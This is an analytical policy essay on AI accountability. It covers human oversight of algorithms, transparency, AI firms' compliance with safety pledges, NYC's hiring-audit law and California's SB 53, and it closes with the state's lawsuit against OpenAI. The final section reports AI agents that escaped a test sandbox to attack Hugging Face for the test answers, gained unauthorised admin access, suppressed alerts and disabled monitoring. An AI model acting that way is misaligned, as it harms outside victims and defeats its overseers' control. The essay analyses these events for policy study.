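Green's evidence shows that human oversight often fails as agencies now practise it, but it does not show that oversight must fail. He calls the possible gains from better design "an open empirical question" and notes that asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's answer can help. One of his sources found that Allegheny County's child welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

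Some of the studies also test a narrower task than a caseworker's job. Participants who see only the facts that the algorithm used can beat it only by making better predictions from the same data, while a caseworker can phone the claimant and learn something new. The evidence on judges is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that a judge who jails a defendant with a low score may have understood the score but feared the headlines if the defendant were released and committed a crime. That is a serious problem, but a better explanation of the score would not solve it.

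Green argues that even a perfect reviewer would help legitimise a bad system. Opposing a tool that expands surveillance or entrenches inequality would be harder, he argues, because the agency could point to its excellent quality control. However, his examples show officials using human oversight to defend a system they had already chosen. They don't show that an agency would have given up the system if nobody had required oversight. Where it would have gone ahead anyway, a mediocre reviewer may still be better than none. Green would keep the reviewers but stop agencies from relying on them without proof.

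### Whether institutions would do better

A council's one advantage over a caseworker is that it reviews a system once instead of deciding a claim every few minutes, so it can postpone a vote, ask for another test or hire an expert.

But institutions work under pressure too. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that formal rulemaking happens only after an agency has finalised its plans, and that the standard 30 days for comment may be too short for a system that took years to develop. If the agency has already paid a vendor, a refusal also means writing off public money. Expertise may be scarcer too, since a councillor probably knows less about software than a caseworker knows about claims. The officials who hear benefit appeals often defer to the algorithm or have no other criteria left to decide by, and councillors may be just as reluctant to contradict a police chief who says that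 a tool catches murderers.

Green offers Cambridge's ordinance as a model but gives no evidence that council votes stop bad systems or improve weak ones. He criticises human oversight policies for lacking the same kind of evidence. Institutional review therefore needs to be tested too, for example by recording how often councils reject or amend proposals and whether the systems they approve later cause harm.

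Green's scheme also places most of the burden of proof on software. He acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants, so a slow approval process could leave people with worse human decisions for longer. A fair comparison would hold the existing process to the same standard.

Approval can also go out of date. Vendors update software, and judges' use of risk scores has changed over time, so a council would have to re-examine systems it had approved. Even then, its vote would come too late for a claimant who needs this week's rent. That is a good reason to treat institutional review as an addition to human oversight, as the EDPS does, rather than a substitute.

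### Visibility without power

Public approval works only if the public can act on what it learns. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, separates "opaque" transparency, which releases information without revealing how an institution really behaves, from "clear" transparency, which reveals that behavior. Accountability can be "soft", when an institution only has to answer questions, or "hard", when it also faces consequences. An agency that announces "a human reviews every decision" is offering opaque transparency. Publishing how many planted errors its caseworkers missed would be clear transparency, but the agency would still face only soft accountability unless someone could make it change. Fox also observes that exposure works partly through shame, so it may not affect people who feel none.

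In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford argue that people can see inside an algorithmic system without understanding it or being able to govern it, and they set out ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure may change nothing if the people who see a problem have no power to act on it, and may then leave them more cynical. An organisation can also bury the important facts in a mass of documents, and a system may change after outsiders have examined it. *Transparent to whom* adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience", which for a benefits system might be a legal aid office with a statistician on call.

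Defenders of transparency can accept much of these arguments, which are against relying on publication alone. *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability* replies that disclosure can lead to accountability if the information reaches the public and people have political means to act on it. It also stresses the value of formal ways to take part in decisions. The Massachusetts water reports support this view, although the breaches they reported to customers were of legal limits that a regulator could also enforce.

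The sceptics' argument therefore applies most strongly to voluntary pledges like those made in Seoul, and less to SB 53, which California's attorney general can enforce in court. Green's second stage is meant to give the public that kind of power over government algorithms, since a council that finds an agency's evidence unconvincing can refuse to let the agency use the system.

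## Do companies keep the commitments they publish?

Outsiders can check whether companies keep some of their published promises. If a company promises to report a model's safety tests, for example, anyone can look for the report. Researchers have checked AI developers' voluntary pledges and a New York City law on hiring software in this way, and in both cases they could confirm much less compliance than the promises implied. This suggests that publishing a promise may not be enough to make a company keep it, but the results are hard to interpret because a company that publishes nothing may have broken its promise, kept it in private, or decided that the promise did not cover it.

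### Scores on the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledges: the original seven, eight more that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

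OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. The average was 52%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely from one pledge to another:

| Pledge | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
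| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top score is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically received full marks. The four indicators for these models are worth 13% of the total score, so a company that made none could have published nothing and still matched Apple's total. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other pledge.

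The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Theft is one of the more serious risks because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

The original seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of the pledges.

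### What a zero means

The companies promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". The researchers scored Anthropic on this using its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's security standard included tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to the weights, so Anthropic scored zero. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned the point.

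Anthropic may have restricted access to its model weights tightly but described the restriction loosely, so its zero on that indicator does not show that any of its engineers could copy them. It was the only one of the 16 companies to indicate that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, which helped it score two out of three on the pledge, tied with Microsoft and OpenAI for the highest score. Wang and colleagues accept that security is a legitimate reason to disclose little, but point out that for each of the three indicators, at least one company disclosed enough.

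Only the public reporting pledge required companies to publish anything, so a company that didn't publish the required information broke it, provided that the pledge covered the model in question. This makes it the study's clearest test of whether companies keep a promise when the public can check. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Companies mostly published what helped them sell and often left out the rest.

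A good score can also mislead. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, its main model in 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. Companies can publish similar descriptions of their red-teaming whether they spend a week on it or three months.

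The wording of the pledges made weak compliance easy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the pledges. The pledge to reward outsiders for finding flaws was so vague that a scheme could arguably satisfy it while excluding many problems with the models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, from their schemes. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although that risk was in the pledges. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

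Vague wording was also a problem for Wang and colleagues, and a main reason their two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report what they have done, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already has a web page that lists the steps it has taken on each of its commitments, though the company itself decides which steps match a commitment.

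### Seoul and the late system cards

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. Most of the leading American developers met the deadline. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

Two other companies that signed the Seoul commitments, China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and France's Mistral, still had not published full frameworks sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year with a panel of seven outside experts. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai had no published framework and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

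System cards have often come late as well. The 2023 pledges called for a report on every "significant" new public release, but left companies to decide which releases were significant. Google described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. It opened the model to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers had examined the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

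None of these companies admitted to breaking a promise. Google relied on its own distinction between experimental and full releases, and OpenAI on its own distinction between frontier and ordinary models. Such distinctions can be reasonable, since a slightly cheaper version of an old model probably doesn't need a hundred pages of safety analysis. But readers can't tell whether an exemption is reasonable or merely convenient without the test results that the missing card would have contained.

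In California, SB 53 has made the release date a legal deadline since January 2026, and critics have already alleged breaches of that law.

### Promises that developers rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's original scaling policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing training or delaying a release if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard that applied to the model to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe.

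OpenAI had accepted the same argument in April 2025, when it revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

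The Future of Life Institute also includes Meta, and concludes that all four companies have weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain red lines. Its reviewers described this as moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

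The companies' argument has some merit, because a developer that stops alone loses influence over how others build AI, and the most careful developer is the most likely to stop. But Anthropic also faced rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. A pledge to pause matters most when competition discourages pausing, so a pledge that lapses under competition gives people little protection when they need it. The revisions are also hard to reconcile with the promise all four companies made at Seoul to stop if a model's risks exceeded their thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves, and no outside body can rule on whether they broke that promise.

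Because both versions of the policy were public, critics were able to compare them within days. Anthropic weakened the pledge but in exchange provided for regular risk reports and outside review, and the institute credits the company with commitments to third-party audits. Neither public criticism nor SB 53 made Anthropic restore the pledge. SB 53 was already in force, but it allows such changes if the developer publishes and justifies them.

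### Two indexes and their trend

The institute's index covers conduct as well as disclosure. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, and these are the overall grades from the latest edition, in July 2026, beside those from December 2025:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
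| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of the changes were small. OpenAI received 2.28 points from the Future of Life Institute and needed 2.3 to keep its C+. The grades are also judgements by seven people, several of whom publicly advocate stricter regulation, and the institute keeps their individual marks confidential. The differences between subjects are more informative than a change of a third of a grade. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. For preparing for existential risks, such as losing control of a far more capable system, no company scored above a D+. The three most open developers are yet among the four that weakened their pause pledges, so openness did not prevent this.

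AI developers have become less open by another measure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual study led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models.

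That fall overstates the change, because the researchers rewrote their indicators for 2025 and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that some companies did become much more secretive, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31. The 13 companies formed three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025). Companies selling similar products to similar customers can thus differ by about 60 points, and Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, with little pressure from the industry as a whole.

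The 2024 edition was more encouraging. Developers sent the researchers reports on their own practices, disclosing previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average. Some companies evidently published more because they were being graded, but the gain did not last, at least at Meta.

The index is also a poor guide to whether a company keeps its safety promises. IBM came first in 2025, but it had scored zero on both red-teaming and protecting model weights in the White House study, which used evidence from a year earlier. A company can be open about its training data without publishing any evidence that it keeps its safety pledges.

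### A legal duty to publish

Voluntary pledges may be too weak a test of publication, and New York City's Local Law 144 offers a stronger one. The law forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

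That autumn, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices as job applicants would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers, mostly from firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

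The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit, 12 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The number of notices is probably an undercount, because the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs and may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

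Even the published reports were of little use to applicants. Students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search, often without success, and no report explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing notice proves nothing

The study does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

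Suppose two banks buy the same software to score applicants' CVs. The first bases 40% of its hiring decision on the score and 30% each on the interview and references. The law covers this bank, so it must commission an audit and publish the results. The second bases 40% on the interview and 30% on the score, so it doesn't have to do either. If neither bank posts an audit, only the first has broken the law, but outsiders can't tell which bank that is because both use the same application form and neither website shows the weights.

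Wright and colleagues call a missing document "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for it. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have chosen to withhold its audit, posted it where nobody can find it, or notified candidates by email. Some of these are violations and others are legal. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

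Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. If that is true, the law changed that employer's conduct, but the employer would still appear in the study as having published nothing.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Each reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also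 had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Employers have a good financial reason to withhold a bad audit. Local Law 144 sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so a bad audit does not breach it, but someone suing for discrimination could use a published one as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. They can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but the published figures are what one would expect if they were.

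### How the city checked

The city could have settled some of this, since it can question employers in ways that students cannot. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how well the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

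The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants were also poorly placed to complain, because they would have to know that a tool had scored them and how much weight the employer gave the score.

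The department also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Publishing the audits therefore did little good, because the department did not read them carefully. It had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither, according to DLA Piper.

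All 32 companies had published an audit, because the department took their names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review could therefore find faults among employers that had at least tried to comply, but it could not detect employers that had published no audit, however many there were. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

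Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. The department refused, citing limited resources, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to study why so few people complained. The Comptroller found that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

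That may change under new leadership. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the department in early 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises employers to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

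More investigators would help, but changing what the law requires of employers would help more. The city could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses a covered tool and how much weight it gives to any automated score, and could publish the statements in one register. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and a false statement would give the city a specific claim to disprove. Employers would object to the paperwork, though a firm that uses no covered tool could complete it in minutes.

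SB 53 has a less serious version of the same weakness. It applies above a threshold of training compute, which is more objective than how heavily a manager weighs a score, but training compute is one of the things developers disclose least about. This matters little for the largest companies, which the law clearly covers. But if a smaller developer near the threshold publishes no transparency report, outsiders, like the Cornell students, will be unable to tell whether it broke the law or wasn't covered.

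## What happens when a breach becomes public?

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI has since faced a second accusation, a state investigation and a lawsuit. Its dealings with California are the fullest record so far of what happens when a developer appears to have broken a published safety promise. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

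### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project is a small non-profit that tracks whether AI companies keep their commitments. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by its own safety framework. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. As the Midas Project read it, the framework required extra protection at that level against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. OpenAI had not added that protection.

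OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. Its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project doubted this because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks of autonomous work.

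Because both documents were public, a group with no access to OpenAI's files could compare them and find a discrepancy that the company had to explain. But the dispute was then about what a sentence meant, which only a court can settle, and only the attorney general can take an SB 53 case to court. In the meantime, the ambiguity helped OpenAI, which had written the sentence. In insurance, by contrast, courts generally read an unclear policy clause against the insurer. If the same rule applied to frameworks under SB 53, developers would have a reason to write clearly, although some might respond by promising very little.

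The second allegation, in September, left less room for interpretation because anyone can check whether a published report contains a risk rating. The group said OpenAI had released its new Astra models without assigning them the risk tiers in its own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. A missing rating doesn't show whether OpenAI skipped the assessment or kept the result private, but SB 53 requires a summary of the results when a large developer releases a new model, so the omission could be a breach in either case.

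No SB 53 penalty is known to have followed either allegation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have stayed inside a closed test environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the state's filing, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the test's answers. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers' models, data or applications.

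According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that its experimental tests were safe and that it ran them under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and environments strong enough to hold the models. Most of these phrases are vague, but "constant oversight" is specific enough to be proved false, because someone watching constantly should notice a two-day attack while it is happening.

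Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. Press reports described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and said that OpenAI ran several evaluations at once, so quickly that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If so, those employees, like a caseworker with 140 files a day, had the authority to stop the system but too little time to recognize when they should.

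The attack became public because the agents hit a company that could detect them and had good reason to complain. Bonta alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, where there was no outside victim and no outsider could have seen it. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them.

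### Why SB 53 required no report

California said that an attack by hundreds of AI agents on a company did not meet the threshold for reporting an incident under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's narrow definition of an incident probably explains why. According to a California Assembly analysis, loss of control counts only if someone is hurt, and nobody was hurt in this case. The closest fit is the category for a model that deceives its developer, but OpenAI could argue that the test provoked the deception, or that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

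SB 53 thus requires reports of disasters but not of most of the warning signs that might come before one. American aviation rules, by contrast, require aircraft operators to notify federal investigators immediately of a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even if everyone lands safely, because the same problem could cause a crash on another flight.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was closer to the aviation model. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of their controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower one.

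The threshold determines only whether a developer must report an incident to the state. A developer that doesn't have to report one may still have broken its framework or misled the public about its safeguards.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

The first official demands came from other states. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, covering the incident itself, earlier intrusions and any internal complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed it could run them safely.

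Such a letter is not an order. Its demand about records has the most force, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence when it had reason to expect a lawsuit. The company does not have to stop testing unless a judge agrees with that demand. Stopping would also conflict with what governments have asked developers to do since 2023, which is to test whether their models can hack before releasing them. Ending those tests would not make a company safer, so the attorneys general were wise to leave room for properly controlled ones.

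California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, including cases where a model had bypassed their security or may have disrupted an online service. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

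A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence, a power that readers of a system card lack. Yet in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI frustrated the inquiry. He says it answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports this alleged obstruction as a central part of the lawsuit.

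### The legal basis of California's suit

Bonta sued under two laws that are much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Typical nuisances are blocked roads and polluted rivers, but Californian cities and counties have extended the concept to consumer products. They used it against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was poisonous, and three of them settled for $305 million in 2019. That precedent may be one reason Bonta stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

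The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. The state also seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats breaking another law as an unlawful practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its published framework, that failure would also breach SB 53, though the suit does not depend on proving such a breach.

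The older laws give the state several advantages. A court can use them to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties. To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI knew they were false. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Judges have also applied the Unfair Competition Law for decades, whereas SB 53 is less than a year old.

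The deception claim centers on OpenAI's published assurances. Bonta contrasts them with what allegedly happened, drawing some of his evidence from OpenAI's later disclosures (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

| What OpenAI assured the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack from the victim |
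| It monitored its models robustly | Agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as OpenAI itself reported in October |
| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

A company that had promised nothing would still face the nuisance claim but would be much harder to accuse of deception. This is good evidence that publishing a commitment binds a company, even without a special AI law. It also shows that candour carries legal risk. OpenAI published the October finding about disabled monitoring and, in November, a research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are now evidence against it. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving penalties for many unintentional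 violations that pilots report promptly, and an AI incident law could do the same.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. The company has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models, but that does not make OpenAI's assurances true. Its published reports are evidence against the charge of secrecy, though they do not explain why it told investigators about so many more incidents than it told the public.

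The case is at an early stage. Bonta wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court. OpenAI may then ask the judge to dismiss the case, perhaps arguing that its assurances were only aspirations, the defence that worked for Hewlett-Packard.

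Advocacy groups are using the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November and joined by Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It too relies on what the companies have published, including Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice it is suing over.

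### Whether the penalty deters

A lawsuit after the event matters most if the prospect of it changes what other developers do beforehand. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company that weighs only money will keep a costly promise if

*p × F > G*,

where *F* is the penalty, *p* is the chance that the company actually has to pay it, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

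The chance *p* is usually lower than it looks because several things have to happen in turn. If half of all breaches come to light, the attorney general sues over 40% of those, and the state wins half its cases, then *p* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. These figures and those that follow are illustrative, except for the legal limits.

Suppose a developer can gain $20 million by skipping a promised test and launching two weeks early. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). If the developer has a 10% chance of paying, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. Even if the developer were certain to pay the current maximum, it would come out $19 million ahead.

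| Sanction | Cost to the company if imposed | Expected cost at 10% | More than the $20 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | No |
| SB 53, 50 violations | $50 million | $5 million | No |
| Unfair Competition Law, 100,000 violations at $2,500 | $250 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Court order that delays a product | $300 million | $30 million | Yes |

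The third row has a precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The company had sent out so many misleading communications that the courts counted some 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each. Nobody yet knows how a judge would count a safety claim on a website that millions of people can read, but the Unfair Competition Law could cost a developer far more than the newer law, despite its smaller penalty.

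California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. That alone would not be enough to deter violations that are rarely caught. A company that makes $20 million from a violation and has a 10% chance of being caught would keep the money nine times out of ten, so the state would have to add a penalty of more than $180 million to make the violation unprofitable on average.

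The other way to deter breaches is to catch more of them. If outside auditors or wider incident reporting raised *p* from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed would fall from $200 million to $40 million. Under SB 53's cap, however, better detection cannot deter a violation worth more than $1 million to the company. For a firm the size of OpenAI, most breaches it would have a financial reason to commit are probably worth more than that.

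The Hugging Face incident was probably not a calculated breach, since nobody at OpenAI had anything to gain from it. If a breach comes from carelessness, the relevant comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the penalties it is expected to save. Suppose that better monitoring costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a penalised incident from 10% to 2%. The monitoring pays for itself only if the penalty is above $62.5 million. A $1 million penalty would justify spending only $80,000 a year.

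A company can lose more than the money it pays in penalties. Customers may leave, staff may resign, and a court order may slow down research, as the last row of the table suggests. These losses depend heavily on the breach becoming public, and they differ between companies. A developer that sells to hospitals and banks, for example, has more to lose from a security scandal than one whose customers mostly want a cheap chatbot.

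### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

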